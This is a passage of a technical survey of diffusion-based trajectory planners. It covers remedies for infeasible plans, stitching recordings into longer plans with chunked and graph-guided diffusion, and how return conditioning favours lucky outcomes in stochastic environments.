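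The vote works very well if errors are independent. If one plan in ten has a bad first step, the chance that most plans have one is 2.8 percent with three plans and about 0.03 percent with eleven. Feng and colleagues' proof assumes independence on the grounds that each plan starts from separate random noise. But all the plans come from the same network, and Lee and Choi's counts suggest that failures cluster. At a junction where the network usually goes wrong, voting would make the wrong choice more likely.

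Sampling more plans per decision raised the score on one hopping task from 74.0 with one plan to 82.6 with 32 and 86.9 with 512. The tree also raised Decision Diffuser's average on block stacking from 56.6 to 65.1. Adding it to a planner that already used the restoration gap raised the locomotion average from 81.2 to 84.0, so the two methods probably correct partly different errors. Maintaining the tree took less than 5 percent of the planning time.

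### Pulling plans back towards the recordings

Lee and Choi's own method, LoMAP, corrects plans while they are still noisy. After a guided denoising step, it estimates the clean plan and finds the 5 to 20 recordings most similar to it. It adds the matching amount of noise to those recordings and works out the main directions in which they vary. If the columns of $U$ hold these directions, the correction is

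$$\tau \leftarrow U U^{\top} \tau,$$

which removes any part of the plan that isn't a combination of them. A plan with 600 numbers can then vary in at most 20 ways. No extra training is necessary, although the planner needs access to the recordings when it acts.

In Lee and Choi's maze tests, steering by the restoration gap reduced wall crossings somewhat, and LoMAP reduced them further. The table gives the percentage of start and goal pairs in the large maze for which at least one plan crossed a wall. The method in the middle row uses the positions of the walls to steer plans away from them.

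| Plans per pair | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 50 | 62 | 66 |
| Diffuser steered away from known walls | 49 | 54 | 61 |
| Diffuser with LoMAP | 35 | 35 | 38 |

Information about where the walls are helped surprisingly little. Lee and Choi suggest that gradients work poorly when the free space has such an awkward shape. A small push can move a point out of a wall, but getting around the wall may require a completely different route.

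LoMAP still left bad plans for more than a third of the pairs, probably because a linear combination of the nearest recordings can go through a wall when those recordings pass on both sides of it. The method works best in the middle and later stages of denoising, when the plan is clear enough to have relevant neighbours.

On the running and hopping tasks, Lee and Choi used the simulator to measure how far each planned state was from the state the planned action would produce. LoMAP reduced the squared error on all nine datasets, by between 8 and 39 percent. In AntMaze, it raised Diffuser's average from 13.3 to 34.2, and the average of a two-level planner, which chooses subgoals first, from 55.3 to 86.7. Lee and Choi acknowledge that staying close to the recordings may also rule out useful new behaviour.

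### Checking the first few steps

Lu and colleagues leave the generated plans alone and change how the agent chooses among them. Their method, SAGE, is an addition to planners such as Diffusion Veteran, which generate many plans and let a critic choose. It trains an encoder $e$, which turns each state into a list of 256 numbers, and a predictor $f$, which takes an encoded state and an action and predicts the next encoded state. For the first $K$ steps of a plan, the *energy* is the average prediction error:

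$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert f(e(s_t), a_t) - e(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert_1.$$

When the planner generates only states, an inverse dynamics model supplies the actions. If no action can lead from one state to the next, the model still returns one. The predictor then estimates where that action would lead, and the mismatch between this estimate and the planned next state raises the energy.

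SAGE discards the 20% of plans with the highest energy and picks the remaining plan with the highest value of $J - 0.1E$, where $J$ is the critic's score and $E$ is the energy. Of two remaining plans, it would choose one with a score of 4.6 and an energy of 1 over one with a score of 5.0 and an energy of 8. Lu and colleagues check $K = 10$ steps of each plan throughout. Checking 20 or more could make the choice worse, because prediction errors build up and averaging over more steps can hide a brief impossible jump.

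To test the energy, they shuffled the actions in short stretches of real recordings. The energy was higher for a shuffled step than for an intact one 94 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the type of task. The encoder was most useful in Kitchen, where the figure was 99 percent, compared with 65 percent for a network that predicted raw states. In Maze2D, a simple linear model did almost as well as SAGE. These tests used real states with the wrong actions, so they don't show how well the energy detects states that the planner generates.

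Across 18 D4RL tasks, SAGE raised Diffusion Veteran's average score by only 2.1 points, and in Maze2D the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The planner and critic were the same with and without SAGE, so the improvement came from the choice among plans. The extra checks added 6.8 percent to the running time.

### Training with a model of the dynamics

The remaining approach is to put the dynamics into the training loss. Zhang and Guo first learn a transition model $\hat T$ from the recordings, then train the diffusion model with an added penalty on its denoised plans:

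$$L_{\text{tr}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat T(s_t, a_t) \big\rVert^2\right].$$

During planning, the method also steers each denoising step towards transitions that are likely under $\hat T$. Removing this steering lowered scores by 1.1 to 4.4 points on six locomotion datasets, about as much as removing the penalty from training.

The penalty directly addresses the omission in the standard loss, but its usefulness depends on the accuracy of $\hat T$. If $\hat T$ wrongly predicts that a ball can pass through a wall, the penalty favours plans in which it does. Zhang and Guo report only scores, so their experiments don't establish how many infeasible plans the method prevents.

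The next table shows the scores before and after each remedy. All the rows start from Diffuser except SAGE's, which starts from Diffusion Veteran.

| | Largest D4RL maze | Locomotion average |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration gap, with penalty | 123.5 → 143.9 | 75.3 → 81.6 |
| Trajectory Aggregation Tree | 123.0 → 133.4 | 77.5 → 81.3 |
| LoMAP | 123.0 → 151.9 | 77.5 → 82.8 |
| Dynamics in training (Zhang and Guo) | 123.0 → 153.2 | 77.5 → 87.9 |
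| SAGE | 197.4 → 200.6 | 82.9 → 84.4 |

Scores are indirect evidence of feasibility. Zhang and Guo's system, for example, also favours high-reward recordings, which could raise its scores even if its plans were no more realistic. Diffusion Veteran scores 197.4 without any of these remedies, far above every repaired version of Diffuser, so correcting infeasible plans doesn't make up for a weaker planner.

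### States unlike the recordings

Only the restoration gap and SAGE's energy give each plan a score that could be used to detect bad plans. Zhang and Guo's penalty and LoMAP are meant to prevent bad plans from forming, as is the restoration gap when it steers the denoising. The Trajectory Aggregation Tree makes the agent less likely to act on a bad plan, but it neither scores individual plans nor prevents bad ones from forming.

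All five depend on the recordings, so they are likely to be weakest when the agent reaches a state that the recordings don't cover. The restoration gap would probably be large for every plan there, including the feasible ones, so it could warn that something is wrong but would do little to help the agent choose a plan. SAGE's predictor would be unreliable there, and because SAGE always discards a fixed share of the plans, the agent would act on one of the remaining plans even if every plan were impossible. A robot could instead stop when every plan has a high energy or a large gap, but neither system does this.

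The Trajectory Aggregation Tree could fail if most of the plans share the same mistake. LoMAP could even create an impossible first step, because it moves the whole plan towards the nearest recordings before the planner overwrites the first state with the agent's real one. If the agent is far from any recording, this leaves a jump between the first two states. Zhang and Guo's method would carry over $\hat T$'s errors about the unfamiliar region. These are predictions based on how the methods work. The experiments used standard benchmarks, where the agent mostly stays in places that the recordings cover.

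### Planning with known dynamics

An engineer who has the equations of motion can avoid much of this problem. One option is to apply diffusion to the controls alone. The planner adds noise to a sequence of controls, simulates where each noisy version leads, and moves towards a weighted average in which cheaper outcomes count for more. With $K$ noisy versions $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$ and costs $J_1, \dots, J_K$, the average is

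$$\bar Y = \frac{\sum_i Y_i\, e^{-J_i/\lambda}}{\sum_i e^{-J_i/\lambda}}.$$

The planner repeats this with less and less noise. It needs no training data, and every trajectory obeys the dynamics because it comes from a simulation.

Long horizons are difficult because the planner needs many more samples as the route gets longer. Suppose a manoeuvre has ten critical moments, and half the possible controls at each one keep the vehicle on course. About one random sequence in a thousand then succeeds. With 20 such moments, about one in a million does.

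*DFLAT* (Yuceel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for *differentially flat* systems, where a smooth curve for a few chosen quantities determines all the states and controls. For a lorry with a trailer, the curve is the path of the midpoint of the trailer's axle. Its direction gives the trailer's heading, and the way it bends gives the lorry's heading and steering angle. DFLAT adds and removes noise on a short list of waypoints and curve shapes, then calculates the controls. The list's length depends on the number of curve segments, not the number of time steps.

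Yuceel and colleagues tested DFLAT on simulated parking and manoeuvring problems. Routes averaged about 20 metres in the short group and 150 metres in the long one. The table gives each method's success rate and its average time on the problems it solved. Safe MPD applies diffusion to controls, and kinodynamic RRT grows a tree of simulated movements until one reaches the goal.

| | Short | Moderate | Long |
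|---|---|---|---|
| Safe MPD | 98.3%, 4.7 s | 33.3%, 6.2 s | 5.0%, 43.2 s |
| MPPI | 86.7%, 26.0 s | 66.7%, 25.9 s | 6.7%, 59.3 s |
| Kinodynamic RRT | 100%, 135.8 s | 100%, 210.5 s | 100%, 182.4 s |
| DFLAT | 100%, 1.1 s | 100%, 1.5 s | 100%, 3.1 s |

Safe MPD and MPPI, which both search over controls, nearly always failed on the long problems. They used the same 100-step horizon on every map, which may have been too short for the longest routes. Safe MPD often stopped before reaching the goal.

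Yuceel and colleagues describe DFLAT's plans as feasible by construction, but this covers only the dynamics. The method penalizes collisions, excessive steering and jackknifing but doesn't rule them out. It also requires a map and a flat system. Quadrotors and fixed-wing aircraft are other candidates, but many systems aren't flat.

Diffusion accounts for only part of DFLAT's success. Before any denoising, a quick search finds a rough collision-free route, which may break the steering limits. Yuceel and colleagues replaced the diffusion stage with other optimisers, starting from the same rough routes, on the long problems with an acceleration-controlled version of the lorry. Random adjustments succeeded 85 percent of the time and a standard gradient method 96.7 percent, compared with 100 percent for diffusion.

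## Can they plan further than the examples they learned from?

Planning further can mean generating a plan with more steps than any recorded trajectory, or stitching together pieces of different recordings. Suppose the ball moves from A to B in 100 steps in one recording, and from B to C in 100 steps in another. A plan from A to C needs both abilities, because it takes 200 steps and follows a route that nobody recorded. A plan from the middle of the first recording to the middle of the second takes only 100 steps, so it needs only stitching.

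Diffuser can easily output a plan longer than its training examples, but the plan may not be any good. In one set of three mazes, each training recording stayed inside a small region that overlapped the next by a single cell. Decision Diffuser, which generates the whole plan at once, reached the goal in 0, 30 and 0 percent of trials in these mazes.

### Why seeing the whole plan can get in the way

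A diffusion model trained on squared error estimates the clean plan behind a noisy array $x$. If it fits its recordings $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ perfectly, the estimate is a weighted average of them:

$$\hat\tau(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \tau_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,\tau_i \rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha)}\right).$$

Each recording's weight depends on how closely the whole array matches it. As the noise falls, the closest recording takes nearly all the weight in every column, and the sampler produces a copy of it. Neither recording in the example starts at A and ends at C, so copying either one can't produce the plan.

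Now suppose the estimate for each column depends only on the ten columns on each side. Every column then has its own weights. The first recording fits best near A, and the second fits best near C. The two look alike around B, so the plan can switch from one to the other there.

The model also has to be able to produce a movement at a different step from the one where it appeared in training. In the second recording, the move away from B starts at step 1, but in the plan from A to C it has to start at step 100. A network that has learned to produce the move only at step 1 may fail to produce it at step 100.

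In *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?*, Clark and Shkurti (2025) call these two properties *local receptive fields* and *shift equivariance*. They trained planners on 50 to 1,000 recordings per task and counted a plan as new only if no single recording contained all of its parts, such as the junctions it passed in a maze. Standard U-Net and transformer planners mostly reproduced combinations that already appeared in a single recording.

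Clark and Shkurti then built Eq-Net, a simple convolutional network with both properties. In a maze that required new combinations, it reached the goal about 84 percent of the time. Giving it information about each column's position cut its success rate to 13 percent. A U-Net never reached the goal, and training it on randomly shifted recordings raised its success rate to only 0.4 percent. The planner therefore needed both properties, though locality mattered more than shift equivariance.

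More data reduced the need for a special network. With enough recordings, every network learned to combine them, and the U-Net and transformer relied more on nearby columns late in denoising.

### How the planner receives the goal

Direct conditioning can also undo locality, because it supplies the start and goal as a separate input that affects every column at once. Inpainting puts these values only in the first and last columns.

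*Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (O'Mahoney, Yu and Havoutis, 2025) compared the two on a robot arm, using flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The recorded movements formed a cross, each running between opposite sides. The test used start and goal pairs that no recording connected. All the plans had 64 steps, like the recordings, so this tested stitching without extra length.

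| Stitching error (lower is better) | Inpainting | Direct conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Transformer | 0.30 | 1.73 |

Direct conditioning multiplied the error by four to six, while replacing the U-Net with a transformer roughly doubled it. The error measures only how far the two ends of a plan are from the requested start and goal, so a plan with low error may still have a middle that the arm can't carry out.

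O'Mahoney and colleagues attribute the U-Net's advantage to a local receptive field. But Clark and Shkurti measured the U-Net's receptive field and found that it covers the whole plan, because the network repeatedly shortens the sequence. This also casts doubt on whether local filters explain the stitching that Janner lists among Diffuser's strengths. A U-Net may still favour nearby columns more than a transformer does.

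The recordings mattered as much as the network. The error was 0.16 when independent random noise was added to each joint's actions during data collection, 0.81 without noise, and 1.62 when every joint got the same random value. O'Mahoney and colleagues suggest that independent noise breaks up fixed patterns among the joints that would otherwise reveal which recording a movement came from.

These findings seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' results on D4RL. Their transformer with long-range attention beat a U-Net on eight of nine tasks. But D4RL contains many long recordings, and its mazes probably don't require much stitching, so a planner can benefit from patterns that span a whole recording. Their planner also replans after every action, which lets it follow one recording for a while and then another. Clark and Shkurti had far fewer recordings and mostly executed each plan to the end.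 Long-range attention is therefore a reasonable choice when recordings are plentiful or cover the whole task, while a local network is safer when they are few and the task requires combining parts of them in a new way.

### Planning in overlapping chunks

Another way to keep a model local is to divide the plan into chunks. Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, present CompDiffuser, which trains one network on short stretches of recordings and uses it to generate every chunk of a longer plan. For chunks $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$, a start $s$ and a goal $g$, it uses

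$$p(\tau \mid s, g) \propto p(\tau_1 \mid s, \tau_2)\left[\prod_{k=2}^{K-1} p(\tau_k \mid \tau_{k-1}, \tau_{k+1})\right] p(\tau_K \mid \tau_{K-1}, g).$$

Each chunk depends directly only on its neighbours. To make a plan, CompDiffuser does the following:

1. Fill $K$ overlapping chunks with random noise.
2. Denoise every chunk by one step, using the noisy overlaps with its neighbours as extra input. The first chunk also receives the start, and the last receives the goal.
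3. Repeat step 2 until the noise is gone.
4. Make several plans this way, keep the one whose overlaps agree best, and blend each overlap into a single path.

Five chunks of 160 states make a plan of 584 states. The plan as a whole is new, but the network never has to generate anything longer than its training examples.

At each denoising step, the chunks can be updated in parallel or in order. Updating them in order takes longer but coordinates them better, because each chunk uses the newly updated version of the one before it. In OGBench's largest maze, each plan for the simple ball took 5.0 seconds with ordered updates and 2.7 seconds with parallel ones. For the four-legged robot, ordered updates raised success from 48 to 65 percent. Luo and colleagues used ordered updates for their main results.

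The next table gives success rates with OGBench's "stitch" data in the largest mazes, where test routes cover up to 30 cells. Generative Skill Chaining is an earlier diffusion method that averages the predictions of neighbouring chunks.

| Percent successful | CompDiffuser | Generative Skill Chaining | Best method without diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 68 | 29 | 50 |
| Four-legged robot | 65 | 20 | 21 |
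| Humanoid | 67 | 5 | 12 |

The 21 percent for the four-legged robot is well above the 2 percent in the original benchmark because Luo and colleagues gave every method more time in these mazes.

CompDiffuser depends heavily on replanning. When the four-legged robot had to follow its first plan to the end, its success rate fell from 65 to 27 percent. The plans in the table contain only positions on the floor, and an inverse dynamics model computes the leg movements. When the plan included joint positions, success fell to 41 percent, and adding joint velocities lowered it to 28 percent.

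Someone also has to choose the number of chunks. With too few, the first and last chunks were in the right places, but those between them didn't connect. With too many, the plan wandered back and forth to use up the extra steps.

### When good chunks make a bad route

Suppose a long wall divides two routes to the goal, and the recordings use both equally often. A chunk that follows either route is realistic, but every chunk has to follow the same one. If the route for each of nine chunks were picked independently, all nine would match about once in 256 attempts. Where neighbouring chunks follow different routes, blending them can put the path inside the wall.

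CompDiffuser's chunks influence one another, so its odds are better than this. But Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, found that in OGBench's largest maze for the four-legged robot, only 15 to 60 percent of CompDiffuser's plans avoided the walls, depending on the task. Their own method steers denoising towards plans whose overlaps agree and which score well on a measure much like the restoration gap.

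Chunks that are farther apart in a plan are harder to keep consistent. Mishra, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* that after one denoising step, the first and last chunks have had no effect on each other. The first may follow the upper route and the last the lower one, leaving the middle chunks with no realistic way to connect them. To address this, they search among many candidate plans during denoising, which takes more computation.

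Sun, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning*, trace part of the problem to missing feedback. In CompDiffuser, the boundary of a chunk influences its interior, but a poor fit in the interior doesn't push back on the boundary. They add this feedback by giving the whole plan a single score to minimise. Leaving out weights that stop overlaps from counting twice, it is

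$$E = \sum_k \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\big\lVert x_k - \mu_k(b_k) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $x_k$ is the chunk, $b_k$ is its boundary, $\mu_k(b_k)$ is the network's prediction for the chunk given that boundary, and $\sigma$ is the noise level.

For example, suppose a chunk has one interior value, now at 1, and a boundary value of −1, and the network predicts that the interior should equal the boundary. CompDiffuser would pull the interior down towards −1. Minimising $E$ also pulls the boundary up towards 1 with equal force, so the two can converge on a shared route.

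This raised success in the largest maze from 77 to 84 percent for the ball and from 72 to 82 percent for the four-legged robot, with little extra computation. But the baselines of 77 and 72 percent come from a new run of CompDiffuser and are 7 to 9 points higher than Luo and colleagues reported, so differences between laboratories are about as large as the improvement. For the humanoid, the new method scored 49 percent, below the 67 percent that Luo and colleagues reported for CompDiffuser.

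### Plans made of pictures

A plan can also be a sequence of images that show what the robot's camera should see. *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) joins short video chunks this way, given an image of the start and one of the goal. An inverse dynamics model then turns the images into actions.

They identify another reason why neighbouring chunks disagree. Let $u_2$ be the picture that two chunks share, with $u_1$ before it and $u_3$ after it. If $u_2$ contains everything that links the past to the future, then

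$$p(u_1, u_2, u_3) = \frac{p(u_1, u_2)\; p(u_2, u_3)}{p(u_2)}.$$

Earlier methods apply this formula to noisy pictures, where it generally fails. Suppose the shared picture shows a cup in either the left or the right gripper. If the picture is clear, it shows which gripper holds the cup, so the earlier chunk provides no further information about the later one. If the picture is noisy, the cup could be in either gripper, and the formula ignores any clues in the earlier chunk. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting error is proportional to a covariance between the evidence from the two sides.

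Their method therefore compares the network's current estimates of the clean pictures. At each denoising step, it pushes neighbouring chunks to agree where they meet, passing corrections forward from the start and backward from the goal. In a simple test, a model trained on short arcs had to join them into a three-petalled flower. Combining noisy chunks left gaps between the arcs, while comparing clean estimates closed them. Zhang and colleagues also report more success on robot tasks with start and goal pairs that were absent from the training data. The method doesn't need extra training, but even if the pictures agree at each join, the robot may not be able to perform the movement between them.

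### Making the recordings longer

*Extendable Planning via Multiscale Diffusion* (Chen, Hamed and colleagues, 2026) joins recordings before training the planner, instead of joining chunks when the agent plans. A diffusion model generates a continuation from the end of one recording. The method finds another recording that passes close to this continuation, then generates a smoother bridge between the two recordings. Repeating this produces longer and longer training examples.

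The original maze recordings were 130 to 160 steps long and covered under 5 percent of the possible start and goal pairs. Adding one original recording per round produced trajectories of about 700 steps after five rounds and raised coverage to more than 65 percent. Joining already extended trajectories produced trajectories of more than 1,500 steps and raised coverage to more than 80 percent.

The final planner doesn't have to plan beyond its training length because the training examples are now longer. But if a bridge clips a wall, the planner may learn to imitate it.

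Long examples are also harder to learn from, so Chen and colleagues use a *hierarchical diffusion planner*, which plans coarsely first and then in detail. For a trip of 1,000 steps, the top level might generate ten subgoals 100 steps apart. The next level places ten states between each pair of subgoals, and the lowest level fills in the individual steps. One network handles every level, and a small predictor chooses the starting level so that short trips don't begin with distant subgoals.

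The table compares this planner with Diffuser and an earlier hierarchical planner that uses a separate network for each level. The goal was always in the same corner, and the extra-large maze was four times the size of the large one.

| Maze score | Large | Giant | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, original recordings | 45.8 | 77.2 | 14.1 |
| Diffuser, extended recordings | 114.4 | 114.6 | 23.0 |
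| Earlier hierarchical planner, extended recordings | 144.3 | 138.4 | 56.4 |
| Chen and colleagues' planner, extended recordings | 166.9 | 177.4 | 82.1 |

In the large maze, longer recordings alone more than doubled Diffuser's score. In the extra-large maze they helped much less, and most of the gain came from planning at several levels. Planning at several levels also helped most in Kitchen. After Chen and colleagues cut the recordings there into ten-step pieces, extending the pieces raised Diffuser's average only from 43.8 to 45.8, while their hierarchical planner reached 59.2.

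### Searching for the route first

The strongest results on OGBench's hardest maze data come from choosing the route before denoising starts. *Plan First, Diffuse Later* (Hassidof, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) presents XDiffuser, which adds a graph search to a trained CompDiffuser.

XDiffuser samples states from the recordings and uses a learned measure of travel time to link those that are close together. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds a route through these links from the start to the goal. XDiffuser then picks waypoints $w_m$ along the route, each with an expected arrival time, and steers the denoising to reduce

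$$E_W = \sum_m \sum_t \lambda_m(t)\, \lVert s_t - w_m \rVert^2.$$

The weight $\lambda_m(t)$ is 1 at the expected arrival time and falls to 0 on either side. The plan only has to pass near each waypoint, so the diffusion model can still smooth corners. The estimated travel time also sets the length of the plan, so nobody has to choose the number of chunks for each task.

The table gives success rates for the four-legged robot. In the "explore" data, the robot picked a new random direction every ten steps, so in most recordings it stays within two or three cells. GAS uses a similar graph but no diffusion, and a learned policy follows the route.

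| Percent successful | CompDiffuser | XDiffuser | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch, medium maze | 96 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| Stitch, large maze | 86 | 90.6 | 96.3 |
| Stitch, giant maze | 65 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Explore, medium maze | 81 | 99.3 | 94.2 |
| Explore, large maze | 27 | 98.5 | 94.2 |

CompDiffuser and XDiffuser use the same trained diffusion model, so the rise from 27 to 98.5 percent is strong evidence that choosing the route was CompDiffuser's main difficulty. GAS reached 94.2 percent without diffusion, which suggests the graph accounts for most of XDiffuser's success there. GAS also did better in two of the three mazes with stitch data. Diffusion may still produce better movement on the noisiest recordings, but its advantage over GAS is much smaller than the gain from using a graph.

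A separate search can also handle tasks that the diffusion model has never seen. Hassidof and colleagues planned for several robots, although the diffusion model had trained only on single robots. They replaced the shortest-path algorithm with one that plans for each robot in turn and treats the robots it has already planned for as moving obstacles. All the robots reached their goals without colliding in 88 percent of trials with two robots and 58 percent with four. When CompDiffuser planned for each robot separately, this happened in 38 percent of trials with two robots and none with four.

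These results weaken the case for using denoising to choose long routes. Graph search can compare many routes and abandon dead ends, while CompDiffuser's chunks have to form a single route by influencing their neighbours. In XDiffuser, a distant goal affects the first move mainly through the graph. Access to later steps still helps the diffusion model with the much shorter planning problem of connecting one waypoint smoothly to the next.

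If the sampled states leave a gap in the maze, the graph search may find no route. The learned travel time is also the same in both directions, so the graph can't represent a ledge that a robot can drop from but not climb. Hassidof and colleagues add that such a simple graph may work poorly when the same action can have different outcomes.

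## What goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance?

If the floor is slippery or a door is sometimes locked, the same action can lead to different results, and the agent can't choose which one occurs. Steering a whole trajectory towards high reward ignores this limit. It favours plans in which the agent acts well, but also plans in which chance events turn out well. A plan that relies on luck may be feasible, but the agent can't make the lucky events happen. This randomness comes from the environment rather than the sampler, so taking a vote across many plans, as Feng and colleagues do, doesn't remove it.

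### A gamble that looks better than it is

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.6, and a gamble, which gives 1 or 0 with equal chance. The gamble's average reward is 0.5, so the safe action is better. Half of the recordings contain the safe action, a quarter contain a winning gamble, and a quarter contain a losing one.

Some planners, such as Decision Diffuser, take the desired return as input. Users normally set it to the highest return in the data, which is 1 here. Every recording with that return contains the gamble, so the planner always gambles and earns 0.5 on average. More data wouldn't help, because the model has correctly learned that agents who earned 1 had gambled.

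Reward guidance has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose it weights each trajectory by $\exp(bR)$, where $R$ is the return and $b$ sets how strongly it favours reward. The share of plans that gamble is then

$$\frac{\tfrac14\left(e^{b}+1\right)}{\tfrac14\left(e^{b}+1\right)+\tfrac12 e^{0.6b}}.$$

| Strength of preference, $b$ | 0 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that gamble | 50% | 50.5% | 78.8% |
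| Planned gambles that win | 50% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| Real gambles that win | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A stronger preference for reward makes the planner choose the worse action more often. The reward weights should change only the agent's choice, but they also change the odds the planner assigns to the gamble.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial on the framework behind Diffuser's reward weights, traces this to the dynamics. Conditioning a trajectory on success replaces the true probabilities of the next state, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, with their probabilities given that everything goes well. The value of an action becomes

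$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp V(s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $V$ is the value of the next state. Because of the exponential, one excellent outcome can outweigh many bad ones. With $b = 5$, the gamble gets a value equivalent to a certain payment of 0.86, well above the safe 0.6. If every action has only one possible outcome, the logarithm and exponential cancel and the problem disappears.

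Exact guidance uses the same kind of average, so a more accurate reward predictor wouldn't remove the bias. Later denoising steps can steer a half-finished plan towards its best outcome, but the agent can't control how a coin lands when it carries out the plan. Keeping plans realistic doesn't help either, because a plan in which a gamble pays off can still be realistic.

### The best of many plans may be the luckiest

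Best-of-N selection can share this flaw even though it doesn't alter the denoising. In the example, a quarter of the unguided plans contain a winning gamble. If the outcome is visible in the plan, a batch of 50 plans will almost certainly include at least one win, and the critic will select a winning plan.

When wins are rarer, the planner's choice depends on how many plans it draws. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action always gives a reward of 10, while another gives 100 with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise nothing. The second action's average reward is only 1. If half the plans contain each action, a batch of 50 includes a win 22 percent of the time, and a batch of 500 includes one 92 percent of the time. Drawing more plans makes the worse choice more likely, even if the critic scores every plan correctly.

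The effect of luck depends largely on whether it shows in the planned states. If a plan has the ball safely across a slippery ledge, Diffusion Veteran's critic gives the value of having crossed, however likely the ball was to fall. But if chance affects only the reward, or comes after the plan ends, the critic averages the returns of lucky and unlucky recordings because it has no way to distinguish them. Decision Diffuser lacks this protection because its labels are the returns that individual recordings earned. A longer horizon can also make selection more vulnerable to luck, since the plan covers more chance events.

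### Averaging over what the agent can't control

The repair is to choose the best action but average over the events that follow from chance. Levine does this by holding the dynamics fixed, so that only the agent's behaviour can change:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1})\right].$$

The gamble is now worth 0.5 and the safe action 0.6. With $b = 5$, the share of gambles falls to 37.8 percent, and it approaches zero as $b$ increases.

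This is harder for a model that learns from whole recordings, because each recording mixes the agent's actions with chance events. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove when a model that imitates successful recordings can reliably achieve the outcome it is asked for. Knowing that a recording had that outcome must not change the probabilities of its chance events. A return of 1 fails this test in the example, because knowing that a recording had that return raises the probability that the gamble won from 50 to 100 percent.

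ESPER sorts recordings into clusters by the agent's behaviour. A second network predicts the next state, and training penalises clusters that improve its predictions, which discourages them from containing information about luck. ESPER then replaces each recording's return with its cluster's average return. In the example, the gambles would all get a label of 0.5 and the safe actions 0.6, so asking for the highest label would select the safe action.

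Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer, which conditions on the actual return, and CQL, which learns the average value of each action. In the table, 1 is the highest possible average return.

| | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gambling task | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, opponent's moves partly random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a puzzle with random new tiles | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

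Yang and colleagues also separate behaviour from luck, but they avoid reducing a recording to one average return because two very different behaviours can have the same average, and a model asked for that average may mix them. Their system learns a short code for the next 20 steps, with a penalty if the code improves predictions of rewards or next states over those made from the past and the current action alone. To act, it samples many codes, estimates the average return for each, and follows the one with the highest estimate. This resembles best-of-N selection, except that the candidates leave out luck and describe only what the agent will do.

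One test of the new system was a choice between two actions that each pay 1 or 0. In one version, the better action pays 1 in 90 percent of attempts but makes up only 10 percent of the recordings, while the other pays 1 in 10 percent of attempts and makes up the rest. Both actions therefore appear equally often among the recordings that paid 1, so a model that imitates those recordings averages 0.5. The new system came close to 0.9, the best possible average.

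Neither paper tested a diffusion planner. One simple way to adapt the idea would be to generate plans without guidance, group them by first action, and compare the average score of each group. With 25 safe plans and 25 gambles, the gambles would average more than 0.6 only about 11 percent of the time, whereas picking the single best plan would almost always select a gamble. But with continuous actions, no two plans start with exactly the same action, so the planner would have to decide which actions are similar enough to group.

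A planner can also generate only the actions and use a separate dynamics model to predict the outcomes, as GTP does. It would still have to simulate each action sequence several times and average the results, because choosing the sequence with the best single simulation would again favor lucky outcomes.

### Few tests on diffusion planners

This problem doesn't show up in most benchmarks. Paster and colleagues note that the usual locomotion tasks and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so, so an agent can often succeed by replaying a promising sequence of actions. Only a few experiments have tested diffusion planners in more random environments, and none of those discussed here isolates the effect of conditioning on lucky outcomes.

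In *Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023) gave each step a 3 percent chance of replacing the chosen action with a random one. The next table gives average scores on six hopping and walking tasks. The scores without randomness come from Ajay and colleagues, as reprinted in *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (Killingberg and Langseth, 2026). IQL learns the values of actions and doesn't generate plans.

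| | No added randomness | 3% random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Diffuser | 92.9 | 53.4 |
| IQL | 85.7 | 61.5 |
| Decision Transformer | 84.4 | 59.0 |

Decision Diffuser went from the best average to the worst. A drop like this would be expected if its plans assume lucky outcomes, but it may also have reacted too slowly, because Zhou and colleagues had it replan at fixed intervals to match the computation their own method used. A random action on these tasks is also more like a disturbance than a chance at a high reward.

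Killingberg and Langseth report that Ajay and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Inferring actions from planned states helped in deterministic environments, but the advantage over Diffuser disappeared as the environment became more random. One plausible reason is that the planned next state may be a lucky result. The inverse dynamics model then returns an action that sometimes leads to that state, but doesn't indicate how often.

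In Killingberg and Langseth's test, a discrete diffusion planner that replanned after every move crossed a slippery frozen lake in 85.5 percent of attempts. It had trained on 30,000 successful crossings, with no examples of falling through the ice. Training only on successes can bias a planner towards risky routes, but the bias is milder here because each crossing either succeeds or fails. Suppose a risky route succeeds two-thirds of the time, a safe route always succeeds, and people try both equally often. The risky route makes up 40 percent of the successful recordings, so imitating them still favours the safe route, but too weakly. The paper doesn't give a score for the best possible strategy, so it is unclear how many of the failures were avoidable.

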